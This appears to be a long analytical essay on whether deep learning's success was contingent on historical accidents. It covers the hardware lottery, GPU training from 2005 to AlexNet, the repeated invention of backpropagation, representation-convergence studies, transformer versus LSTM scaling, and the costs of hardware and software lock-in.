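In the early 1980s, a collection of essays co-edited by Geoffrey Hinton, who later led the Toronto group, argued that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. Several teams tried to build them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) cites seven publications on fast neural hardware from 1990 to 1999. Hooker describes two chips from that decade as promising but short-lived.

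One reason they failed is that ordinary chips kept getting faster. If CPUs double in speed every two years, a special chip that is eight times faster when engineers start designing it loses its lead in six years, and the design work may take three of those years. Hooker puts the cost of a new chip at $30–80 million. A company could recover that only by selling to many buyers, and neural networks had no consumer market. Thinking Machines, which made a massively parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after it lost its funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

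Steinkraus, Buck and Simard wrote in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that dedicated machine-learning hardware "most often ends up in disaster". One of them had seen or joined several such projects. Buyers had problems too, because the machines were expensive and unreliable, came without software libraries, and were obsolete within a few years. Researchers couldn't share their results with anyone who didn't own the same machine. The chip was of little use without programs, and few people would write programs for a chip that hardly anyone had. David, writing about the typewriter business, called this kind of dependence technical interrelatedness.

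Rule-based AI failed in a similar way. Expert systems, the commercial programs built from rules, needed specialised computers and lost their market to cheap desktop machines in the late 1980s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The dominance of CPUs therefore hurt any approach that needed its own hardware, and did not lead to the success of rule-based AI. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which learn from examples by finding the widest gap between categories. Neural networks eventually had to outperform this method rather than rule-based systems.

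### Borrowing the gamers' chips

Graphics cards solved most of these problems because gamers bought them. In 2005 a high-end card cost $200–500, and each new generation ran programs written for the previous one.

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI graphics card to find text in images, and it ran their network about 20 times faster than a CPU. They did not train the network on the card, though people sometimes cite the paper as the start of GPU training. A year later, Steinkraus and colleagues did train a network on a graphics card, to recognise handwritten digits. Graphics cards then accepted only drawing commands, so the team had to express the arithmetic as drawing. They stored the weights as pixel colours and rendered triangles whose new colours were the results. Even a two-layer network needed about twenty small drawing programs.

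The gain was modest. Nvidia's card trained the largest network tested 3.3 times faster than a basic CPU program, but Intel's optimised software made the same CPU 2.2 times faster, reducing the card's lead to about 1.5 times. On a small network, the optimised CPU was faster. ATI's card was faster than Nvidia's, but it rounded numbers too coarsely to add up many tiny changes to the weights, and the network trained on it ended with about twice the error rate.

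The same paper contains probably the most direct evidence for a hardware lottery. Steinkraus and colleagues considered several learning methods for the GPU and chose neural networks, which suited the chip. They ruled out support vector machines, decision trees and others because these needed too much access to memory. This was one team's judgement about one generation of cards, but it shows engineers picking an algorithm because of the hardware, at a time when neural networks were out of fashion.

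In 2006 Chellapilla, Puri and Simard's *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* showed how to turn the computations of convolutional networks into matrix multiplications and run them on GPUs. Late that year Nvidia announced CUDA, which let programmers write general programs for its chips without framing them as graphics tasks. Hooker slightly overstates the case in calling neural networks an "entirely unimagined use case" for GPUs, since Ian Buck, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, already worked at Nvidia when it appeared. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was thinking of uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration, according to Understanding AI. Investors disliked the expense, and a more cautious company might have dropped CUDA. Nvidia's shares had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three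 years.

By 2009 several groups were training networks with CUDA. At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, 2009) found that a GPU was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU, with the biggest gains on the biggest networks. Training a network with 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. The comparable networks they found in earlier papers had fewer than four million weights. In Bonn, Scherer and Behnke (*Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, 2009) sped up convolutional networks about a hundredfold, for use on photographs. In Toronto, Hinton's group trained a network to recognise speech. Nvidia refused to give Hinton a free card, though he had told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy them.

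### ImageNet and AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007. She wanted labelled photographs of nearly every kind of object, many times more than the 9,000 in her previous collection. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. They finished in two years by using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that had opened a couple of years before the project began. The finished dataset had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

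Hardly anyone noticed when Li presented ImageNet in 2009, so she turned part of it into an annual contest. Support vector machines won in 2010 and barely improved in 2011, when fewer teams entered. Li wondered whether the dataset was too hard. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, which they had trained on two Nvidia gaming cards. Its five guesses included the right label for 85% of the images, ten percentage points more than the previous winner's.

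Understanding AI describes AlexNet as essentially LeCun's network made far larger, with 60 million weights instead of 60,000. Size was the main difference, but *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also credits neurons that train faster and a new way to stop the network from memorising its examples, so LeCun's design would probably have done worse at the same size.

Google was meanwhile training large networks without GPUs. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 16,000 CPU cores in 1,000 machines. It learned from 10 million unlabelled images, yet some of its neurons came to respond to faces or cats. Hooker writes that another team solved the same task a year later with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

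That describes one server, and not quite correctly. Coates, Huval and colleagues built servers with four GPUs and two four-core processors each, and needed three of them to repeat Google's result (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). The full comparison is 16,000 CPU cores against 24 cores and 12 GPUs, which is still remarkable. The Register (2013) put the cost at about $1 million for Google's system and $20,000 for the GPU one. The second figure fits three servers better than the 16 that Coates and colleagues eventually used, whose 64 GPUs alone would probably have cost more.

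### What Hooker claims

*The Hardware Lottery* defines a winning idea as one that succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. The history of GPUs is good evidence that neural networks succeeded because they suited the hardware. To meet the rest of the definition, they would also have to be no better than the methods they beat, and Hooker doesn't try to show this. Her main example is the decades in which neural networks were losing, and she treats neural networks as a good idea that the wrong hardware held back.

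So Hooker's evidence is mostly about timing. Bad luck with hardware can delay a good idea for thirty years, and it may be delaying another one now. Her example is capsule networks, a design for image recognition that runs badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same argument to generative AI. GPUs sped up deep learning, but chips tuned for transformers could hold back rivals such as text diffusion.

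She also admits that such claims are hard to check. When discussing whether today's chips can serve entirely new research directions, she writes that it is "hard to model the counterfactual" in which an idea gets different hardware. The same difficulty applies to the past, since we can't observe how research in the 2000s would have gone without video games.

### Why the trials had to be cheap

The pseudonymous essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, explains the long delay differently. With the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive neural networks years earlier on the supercomputers of the day. But finding those techniques took a great many failed experiments, and nobody would pay for supercomputer time to run them. Researchers could find the techniques only once experiments became so cheap that someone with almost no funding could afford many failures.

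Suppose a researcher with one machine needs 200 attempts to find a design that works. At three weeks per attempt, roughly the time Microsoft's handwriting networks took to train in 2005, the search takes more than eleven years. At one day per attempt, it takes less than seven months. Researchers might spend seven months on an idea that their colleagues consider dead, but probably not eleven years.

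gwern adds that neural networks looked worse than their rivals for as long as computers were weak. With little data and computing power, researchers do better by building their own knowledge into a program. The approach that improves most with scale therefore looks like the worst one early on, gets little funding, and goes on looking bad.

The GPU copy of Google's experiment fits this account. Coates and colleagues also trained a network with 11 billion weights, about six times as many as in their copy of Google's, but its best neurons were slightly worse than the smaller network's at picking out faces, people and cats. They concluded that they had not yet found the right combination of algorithm and design. Computing power alone was not enough, even in 2013. But LeCun's cheque reader shows that researchers could find some of the right techniques slowly on small machines.

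gwern concludes that in no alternative history do neural networks win in the 1970s, because every extra good idea would have arrived before anyone could test it properly. If so, the date of deep learning's success depended mainly on the price of computing, and the accidents of the 2000s matter only as far as they changed that price.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

Hooker thinks breakthroughs usually need several things to go right at once, and that a single missing factor can prevent one. But a missing factor prevents a breakthrough only if nothing else could have replaced it. The delays below are rough estimates based on recorded dates and speeds.

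| Ingredient removed | Possible substitutes | Likely delay | What might have been lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Large clusters of CPUs; later, chips built for AI | Three to ten years for universities, less for the richest companies | The chance for small, poorly funded groups to make the breakthrough |
| CUDA | Drawing commands; another maker's software | One to three years | Nvidia's dominance |
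| ImageNet | Speech recognition; other image contests | One to two years, mainly in image recognition | A public victory that convinced the field almost at once |
| Toronto's entry in 2012 | Groups in Switzerland, Bonn and Stanford; Google | About a year | Krizhevsky's software |
| Hinton's whole career | The Swiss group, and perhaps LeCun | Unknown, possibly many years | Much of the research community |

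In 2010 a Swiss group led by Dan Cireşan and Schmidhuber reported in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* that GPUs trained large networks more than 40 times faster than CPUs. They also estimated that computing power per euro had grown 100-fold to 1,000-fold per decade. At those rates, CPUs would have needed five to eight years to make up a factor of 40, or three to five years if careful programming had cut the GPU's lead to a factor of ten. But Raina and colleagues noted that single CPUs were already running into limits on power, so catching up could have taken longer.

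A company like Google need not have waited for GPUs. In 2012, the year of AlexNet, Dean, Corrado and colleagues trained networks on tens of thousands of CPU cores and got the best results to date on a version of ImageNet with 21,000 categories (*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*). They also sped up the training of a network for a commercial speech recognition service. But this work was only partly independent of the work on GPUs. Andrew Ng co-wrote that paper, Stanford's 2009 paper on GPUs and the 2013 paper that repeated Google's experiment. Without the early GPU results, Ng might have had a harder time interesting anyone in using a thousand machines to train a network.

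Without CUDA, the work of training neural networks on GPUs would have been slower and more unpleasant but still possible, since researchers had done it before CUDA existed. AlexNet would have been miserable to write in drawing commands. ATI was also adapting its chips for general computing, according to *Dive into Deep Learning*. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues expected manufacturers to keep making GPUs more flexible because they had strong commercial reasons to do so. Nvidia's dominance was much less secure than the use of GPUs. Krizhevsky's code for Nvidia chips was the industry standard for several years, which gave everyone who came later a reason to buy them. If Nvidia's board had lost patience with CUDA in 2008, deep learning might now run on another company's chips and software.

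The ImageNet contest could easily have ended early, since Li was reluctant to hold it a third time. But neural networks were already succeeding elsewhere. In 2009 Hinton and two students spent a summer at Microsoft and, within months, matched a speech recognition system that the company had worked on for more than a decade. In 2010 the Swiss group's network beat every published result on a standard set of handwritten digits, using plain backpropagation. Other networks won contests to recognise traffic signs and to screen molecules for possible drugs. Without a large labelled collection of photographs, networks would have taken longer to recognise everyday objects. The other victories were less public, and some researchers might have gone on treating them as special cases.

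If Krizhevsky's team in Toronto had missed the 2012 deadline, another team would probably have won with a similar network within a year or so. Removing Hinton from the beginning is a much bigger change. He co-wrote the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, had LeCun as a postdoctoral researcher, took neural networks to Microsoft, and taught the student who took them to Google. Several of the listed substitutes that look independent therefore depended on him. Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, which had fast GPU networks two years before AlexNet, is the clearest exception.

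Even the longest of these delays would have kept neural networks from winning only if a rival had become entrenched in the meantime. The most likely rival was the support vector machine, but its results on ImageNet had almost stopped improving. A few more years might have brought better versions of it, or a different method that nobody has thought of because the field moved on. But researchers had little reason to stay with support vector machines, and they would still have been looking for something better when neural networks arrived.

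## The case that deep learning would have won anyway

Without video games or ImageNet, neural networks would probably have succeeded a few years later. A stronger claim is that they would have succeeded in almost any history in which people kept trying to build AI. The evidence for this is limited because most of it comes from neural networks themselves, and nobody knows how a rival approach would have done with the same money and attention.

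### The same method, found several times

In 1960 Henry Kelley published a precursor of backpropagation in control theory, the mathematics of steering things such as aircraft and missiles. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis on how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Paul Werbos worked it out in 1971, struggled for years to publish it, and by 1982 was proposing it for neural networks. David Rumelhart rediscovered it in 1982, and his 1986 paper with Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own group features in the story, adds in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) that Shun-Ichi Amari proposed training many-layered networks by gradient descent in 1967 and tried it with a student.

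These people worked in different countries and mostly on different problems. According to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, Rumelhart later counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries.

Convolutional networks also appeared several times, but less independently. Kunihiko Fukushima designed the basic layout in 1979, Alex Waibel combined convolutions with backpropagation for speech in 1987, and LeCun's team applied such networks to images from 1989. Hinton worked with both Waibel and LeCun, so this looks more like one idea passing between colleagues than three separate inventions.

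In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which two or more teams invented at about the same time. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* objects that lists of famous cases show only that this can happen. In studies of ordinary scientific papers, another team publishes the same result first only about 2–3% of the time. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54–67%. For an important idea that many people are pursuing, the yearly chance might be 10%, which would lower the chance of a twenty-year gap to 12%. So a field that lost any one discoverer would probably still arrive at its main ideas, but it could miss some of the details.

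New Things Under the Sun makes an exception for ideas whose importance only becomes clear later, since few people look for them. Backpropagation seems to have been one of these. When Rumelhart told Hinton about it in 1982, Hinton explained why it wouldn't work and developed Boltzmann machines, an early kind of energy-based model, instead. Later Hinton asked a research group of ten students for a volunteer to program backpropagation, and nobody offered. Rumelhart himself chose to lecture on something else in 1983.

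People kept discovering backpropagation because control engineers and numerical analysts needed the same mathematics for other purposes. This suggests that someone would have invented it even if its first inventors had not. It doesn't show that the method would have been widely adopted, since for two decades hardly anyone who had it did much with it. Part of the reason was the cost of computing, which Schmidhuber estimates fell about 1,000-fold between 1970 and 1985.

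Repeated invention also doesn't show that a method is good, because several people can independently invent something mediocre. Terrence Sejnowski, who had developed Boltzmann machines with Hinton, tried backpropagation in 1983 and found it about ten times faster than their own method, and more accurate if left to run longer. This is better evidence than another rediscovery because Sejnowski had reason to favor his own method, but it compares backpropagation with only one rival.

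### The brain as a second example

The human brain is a large network that learns, and it evolved without graphics chips or computer scientists. It shows that a network of fairly simple units can master language and mathematics. Evolution and engineering may have reached the same kind of system independently.

Artificial neural networks were not developed entirely independently of brains, though. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the first artificial neurons on real ones in 1943, and later researchers kept borrowing from biology. If brains had worked differently, people would probably have copied that instead. Evolution also had only living cells to build with, so even though it produced a network, that doesn't mean a network is the best thing to build out of silicon.

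The brain is weak evidence that backpropagation in particular would have won anyway, because imitating neurons may have delayed this method, which made artificial networks work. Early researchers believed that a neuron either fires or doesn't, so they gave their artificial neurons an output that jumps from 0 to 1, but backpropagation needs an output that changes smoothly. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained a single layer by gradient descent around 1960, then spent years failing to train two layers of all-or-nothing units. Hinton's students later objected to backpropagation partly because real neurons can't send each other exact numbers.

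Some neuroscientists compare artificial networks with brains more directly, by checking whether images that a network represents similarly also produce similar activity in a person's visual cortex. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) found that untrained networks with random weights matched the first visual area of the cortex at least as well as trained ones, under all four learning rules tested. If networks and brains were discovering the same thing, training should have improved the match. Backpropagation did improve it slightly in an area that responds to objects. Much of the resemblance in early vision apparently comes from the wiring that engineers give a convolutional network before training.

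### Chips built for neural networks

Once neural networks had paying users, companies designed chips for them from scratch. Jeff Dean of Google explains in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that neural networks are easy to design chips for because their arithmetic is so uniform that the chip can leave out much of what a CPU needs. They also tolerate low precision. Many scientific calculations need 32 or 64 bits per number, but a neural network can usually train with 16 and run with 8 or even 4. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more of them fit on a chip.

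Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) ran trained networks using 8-bit whole numbers. According to Dean, it was between ten and a hundred times better than the CPUs and GPUs of the time, both in speed and in work done per watt. Later TPUs could also train networks. Nvidia adapted its own designs to low-precision arithmetic, and investors funded start-ups such as Graphcore and Cerebras to make competing chips.

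This is a serious problem for the view that deep learning owes everything to games. According to the short essay *Would we have invented GPUs just to run ANNs?*, artificial neural networks would probably also have proved useful on CPUs alone, and people would then have paid for special chips, several years later than they did.

However, Google built the TPU after neural networks had already succeeded on hardware that other customers had paid for. The neural chips of the 1990s had no such customers and disappeared. A method usually gets its own chip only after it has succeeded on existing ones, so a method that runs badly on both CPUs and GPUs has no obvious way to get one. The TPU shows that deep learning could work without GPUs, but it is little evidence of whether a different approach, given its own chip in 2005, would have lost.

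### Millidge's answer to the hardware lottery

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, argues against the hardware lottery. He thinks brains and deep learning systems follow the same recipe, in which a large, flexible network learns from a lot of data to predict its input. He sees the methods that won as adaptations of this recipe to particular hardware, and he attributes most of the visible differences between brains and machines to the hardware.

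A brain runs on 10–20 watts, so its neurons fire slowly and most pairs of neurons are unconnected. It must learn from events one at a time, as they happen. Its working tissue is nearly a flat sheet, which suits multiplying a grid of connections by one list of signals but not by many lists at once. The brain therefore handles time by feeding its activity back into itself and refining the result over several passes.

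A GPU can draw 700 watts or more. It multiplies large, dense grids of numbers quickly but is slow to fetch them from memory. Engineers therefore train on thousands of examples at once, connect nearly everything in the network to everything else, and have transformers treat a word's position in time as one more dimension of the grid. On this account, the transformer is roughly the form that learning by prediction takes on a GPU.

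Millidge adds that the hardware isn't arbitrary either. Memory takes up space on a chip, so designers can fit only a little of it beside the arithmetic circuits, and the chip must fetch other data from further away. By his estimate, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about as many operations per second as a brain. But it has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a brain has between one and ten trillion synapses, all of which can be active at once.

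But brains obey the same physics, and they store memories where they compute. Physics therefore permits at least two designs, and people developed one of them. Millidge concedes that brain-like hardware opens a parallel line of technology that researchers have explored far less, and he says he is putting his thesis more strongly than he believes it.

That concession supports much of Hooker's argument. If each type of hardware favours its own methods, then the order in which the hardware arrived helped to decide which methods people now use. The remaining dispute is mostly about how broadly to describe the method that won. A large network that learns by prediction might have emerged on almost any hardware, but a dense transformer trained by backpropagation probably needed something like a GPU. The evidence for shared principles also comes from two examples, and engineers partly copied one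 from the other.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

Millidge's case would be stronger if networks with different designs learned to represent the world in the same way. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations converge on a shared model of reality as the networks grow and improve, whatever their design and whether they learn from text or images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, many accidents of history would hardly matter, because any successful learner would end up with much the same representations.

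Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the ten others whose representations in a vision model were closest to its own. They did the same for the captions with a language model, and the score was the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. If two out of ten matched, the score was 0.2, while unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores when compared with vision models.

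*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways similarity scores can rise without convergence. Larger networks produce longer lists of numbers, and several popular measures give unrelated lists a positive score that grows with their length. Deeper networks are also more likely to get a high score by chance, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Comparing two 48-layer networks instead of two 12-layer networks raises the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304.

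To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched their images, and measured how high the scores went by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that text and image models agree in much detail even on neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, the closest match to a car may be any other car. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make, so their lists of neighbours no longer match. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data went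 on agreeing as the collection grew. Better language models had tended to score higher, but that trend levelled off among recent models. This evidence suggests that text and image models share only broad categories.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these findings conflict less than they seem to, because the measures set different standards for what counts as agreement. Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained ones were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). That suggests the models resemble each other partly because they are all transformers. The study used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated by size, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

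The most striking counterexample involves very small networks. In an online experiment called Picbreeder, people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the networks that drew those pictures reproduced with random changes. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network to draw exactly the same skull as a Picbreeder network. Displaying what each neuron did as a picture showed that the bred network had divided the drawing into sensible parts, while the trained copy had the same information mixed together across many neurons. The follow-up study *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that altering the copy's weights distorted the image incoherently.

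So two networks can behave identically and work very differently inside. But breeding and training weren't the only difference, because Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, while the copy was trained to match one. Kumar and colleagues think evolution aimed at a single target would probably produce a similarly tangled network. Nobody has made this comparison at the scale of a language model.

A more general limitation of the convergence studies is that nearly all the networks in them learned by backpropagation, on GUPs or similar chips, from text and images that people had made, so some similarity among them is to be expected. Even complete agreement might mean only that they had picked up the same misleading correlations, a risk that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises. Somebody would have to fund a different kind of system until it was about as capable before anyone could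 test whether it would converge with them.

### How much came from scale, and how much from the transformer

As an undergraduate in 1990, Jeff Dean split the training of a neural network across 64 processors, hoping this would be enough to make it useful. He later estimated that a useful network needed about a million times more computing power than the machines of 1990 had, and that computers began to reach that level around 2008. If most of deep learning's progress came from growth in computing power, the particular designs and the accidents that produced them mattered less.

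The best measurement compares transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained both at a range of sizes and recorded how much computing each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Because the gap widened with scale, they extrapolated it to about 77 times at 2017 computing budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. Most of the other changes they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and the changes made to transformers since 2017 showed no sign of mattering more at larger scale.

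An LSTM trained with a 2023 level of computing would thus perform about as well as a transformer trained with 1/352 as much. The computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so the LSTM would be roughly four years behind. Over about a decade, training computation grew about ten-million-fold, while all improvements in methods together made that computation an extrapolated 3,360 times more effective. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the progress and the transformer for about a quarter. A world without transformers would probably have had language models anyway, but weaker and more expensive ones.

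The 352 figure is based on arithmetic operations rather than hours, so it doesn't simply reflect how well transformers suit GPUs. The gap in hours would probably be wider, because a model that reads word by word leaves much of a GPU idle.

The 2023 figure is a long extrapolation, though. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the measured trend would change the figure a lot. The comparison also left out later LSTM designs. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas the field had spent years learning to scale transformers. They accept that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. As a precedent, they mention that researchers long believed plain gradient descent was much worse for transformers than a refined version called Adam, until a later study found settings that nearly eliminated the difference.

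So the transformer's clearest win was over a neglected design, while the transformer itself was well funded. Neglect may explain part of the gap, but nobody can say how much. As gwern argued about neural networks, a design whose advantage appears only at scale can look unpromising in small trials and go unfunded.

The transformer also had forerunners. *Five Months in Munich* traces mechanisms resembling attention to Schmidhuber's work between 1991 and 1993. It credits the 2017 paper with a particular combination of parts, including matrices whose shapes suited the hardware. Someone was therefore likely to invent some form of attention, but the transformer's success was partly due to the chips it ran on.

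### Human text, and a judgement for each layer

Pretraining on human text depends on people having put a large part of what they knew onto the internet by the 2010s, in a form that anyone could copy cheaply, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Major labs were also training systems on other kinds of experience at the time. Google's 2012 network learned from frames of YouTube videos, and DeepMind's best-known systems of that decade learned by playing games.

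Somebody would almost certainly have trained a large network on text, because it is compact and already divided into human concepts, and because engineers had been predicting the next word for speech recognition since long before deep learning. It is much less clear that text had to become the foundation of the most general systems. The choice matters because if text and image models share only broad categories, as Koepke and colleagues found, then a system trained mainly on video might sort the world differently in its details.

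The case for learned systems is unusually strong because a rival approach was tried for a long time. The Cyc project employed people to write down millions of pieces of knowledge by hand, and Dean judges that it made little progress towards machines that learn for themselves. Dean is not neutral, but the main competitor to neural networks by 2008, the support vector machine, was also a learned system.

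The table below judges how contingent each layer looks, and its last column gives the confidence in that judgement.

| Layer of the paradigm | How contingent it looks | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned systems | Very little | Brains learn; hand-written knowledge had a long trial in Cyc and stalled | High |
| Neural networks | Somewhat | Brains are networks; artificial ones kept improving with more computing; no other kind of learner had comparable investment | Medium |
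| Training by backpropagation | Its invention hardly at all, its dominance somewhat | Several separate discoveries; much faster than Boltzmann machines; brains probably don't use it in this form | Medium |
| Massively parallel digital chips | Little, once neural networks had users | Clusters of CPUs, then GPUs, then TPUs all did the job; brain-like chips had no comparable trial | Medium |
| Nvidia GPUs and their software | Very | TPUs work without them; ATI had rival cards; CUDA depended on one company's patience | High |
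| Transformers | Moderately | Attention had forerunners; a large measured lead over LSTMs, which had far less tuning | Low to medium |
| Pretraining on human text | Moderately | Cheap text was a by-product of the internet; video and games had strong backers; no equally capable system without text exists for comparison | Low |

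## What leaving deep learning would cost now, and how likely it is

A researcher who wants to build AI in an unusual way needs chips that run it well, software that supports it and colleagues who know how to improve it. Most AI chips, software and researchers now specialise in a few kinds of neural network. The first effect of this lock-in is that other approaches cost more to try. A handful of studies give some idea of how much more.

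### Capsule networks

In 2017 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a capsule network, a design for recognising objects from their parts. A capsule outputs several numbers, where an ordinary artificial neuron outputs one. The numbers describe how likely it is that a particular part, such as a nose, is in the image, and its position, size and angle. Each capsule then predicts the larger object that the part belongs to. If the nose capsule and the mouth capsule both predict a face in the same place and at the same angle, the network strengthens their links to the face capsule. It repeats this step, called routing, several times for every image.

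In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), Barham and Isard describe trying to run a version of this design on AI chips. According to *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey of the field, their version needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the weights of their convolutional network. Their version still ran significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

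Much of the trouble was in the software. Capsules ran reasonably well on a CPU, but GPUs and TPUs reach full speed through *kernels*, small programs that experts tune for one operation on one chip. Experts write kernels for common operations, and the capsules' way of making predictions was not one of them. The best option was to combine existing kernels, but this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. The alternative was to let a compiler write new kernels. When Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary convolution, one result was still eight times too slow after an hour's search.

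Routing is also a poor fit for the GPU itself. *Enabling Highly Efficient Capsule Networks Processing Through A PIM-Based Architecture Design* (2019) reports that routing is slow because the GPU's cores can't share intermediate results, which causes heavy traffic to off-chip memory, and because the cores spend time waiting for one another.

Capsule networks needed so many computing resources partly because of their design, though. *Learning with Capsules* estimates that the original version would need about 2 quadrillion weights to handle an image 512 pixels square. A later version, in which capsules connect only to others nearby, needs about 1.5 million.

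Capsule networks also had problems that a faster chip would not have fixed. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 variants and found that they did not do what Hinton had intended, which was to assemble parts into wholes differently for each image. In a variant with 16 capsules per layer, a capsule in the second or third layer had fewer than two effective destinations across all the images, so the assembly hardly changed. More than half the capsules in the third and fourth layers had stopped working because the gradients that should have adjusted them had shrunk to almost nothing. The best capsule network labelled 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 90% for the best transformers and convolutional networks.

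Ordinary deep networks also suffered from shrinking gradients, until researchers ran many experiments and found ways around the problem. Experiments on capsules were slow, so gwern's argument about ease of testing applies, and people may have given up before finding the fixes. But supporters of any failed method could say the same, so capsule networks do little to show that researchers passed up a better method. They are still good evidence that unusual methods take more work to test.

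### Moving software from one AI chip to another

Google's TPUs do much the same arithmetic as Nvidia's GPUs, so switching between them should be about the easiest hardware change there is. To measure how easy it was, Mince, Dinh, Sara Hooker and colleagues sampled just over 60 functions from each of three popular machine-learning libraries for *The Grand Illusion* (2023), and ran each function's tests on both kinds of chip.

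| Library | Functions that failed some or all tests on a GPU | Functions that failed some or all tests on a TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Functions that did run were often slow. In PyTorch, 81% of them took more than ten times as long on the TPU. The worst slowdown was in a function that sorts a list, which went from 0.16 milliseconds to almost a second. The 20 most popular functions in PyTorch failed about as often as the rest, so developers had not made the popular ones more portable. Using a newer GPU made almost no difference to the failure rates.

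These figures probably overstate how much performance a whole AI system would lose if moved to different hardware. Many of the tests take a fraction of a millisecond on a GPU, so fixed start-up time may explain the most extreme slowdowns. PyTorch's main function for convolutions, which does most of the computation in an image network, took only about 1.5 times as long on the TPU as on the GPU. The software also dates from 2022 and early 2023.

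JAX, which its developers designed with TPUs in mind, worked almost everywhere, and 92% of its functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU. So the obstacle was mostly that nobody had adapted PyTorch to TPUs. A company the size of Google can pay for that work, but a university group usually can't. Adapting software to neuromorphic chips would be much harder, because they don't do the same arithmetic.

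### Why each investment in the winner makes rivals dearer

Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write in Computer Architecture Today that researchers adapt to the chips they have. Researchers restate problems as chains of matrix multiplications because they then benefit from decades of tuning with no extra work. Chipmakers see the demand and build chips that are even better at matrix multiplication. A different kind of chip then has the same problem as the neural chips of the 1990s. People don't adopt it because it lacks software, and developers don't write software for it because it has too few users.

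Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, apply the same reasoning to people's skills. A field always has to choose between exploiting what works and exploring something else. Like a purchase in Arthur's model, each research paper that exploits an existing method makes that method easier to exploit next time, because it adds tools, published results and practical know-how. Someone who uses a different kind of statistical method to try to beat neural networks at image recognition has to do without all of these.

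One of their examples suggests that the effect is large enough to distort comparisons. Transformers overtook convolutional networks at recognising images, but convolutional networks became competitive again on large image collections when researchers gave them some of the engineering improvements that had accompanied transformers. Part of the transformers' lead had come from the extra attention researchers gave them.

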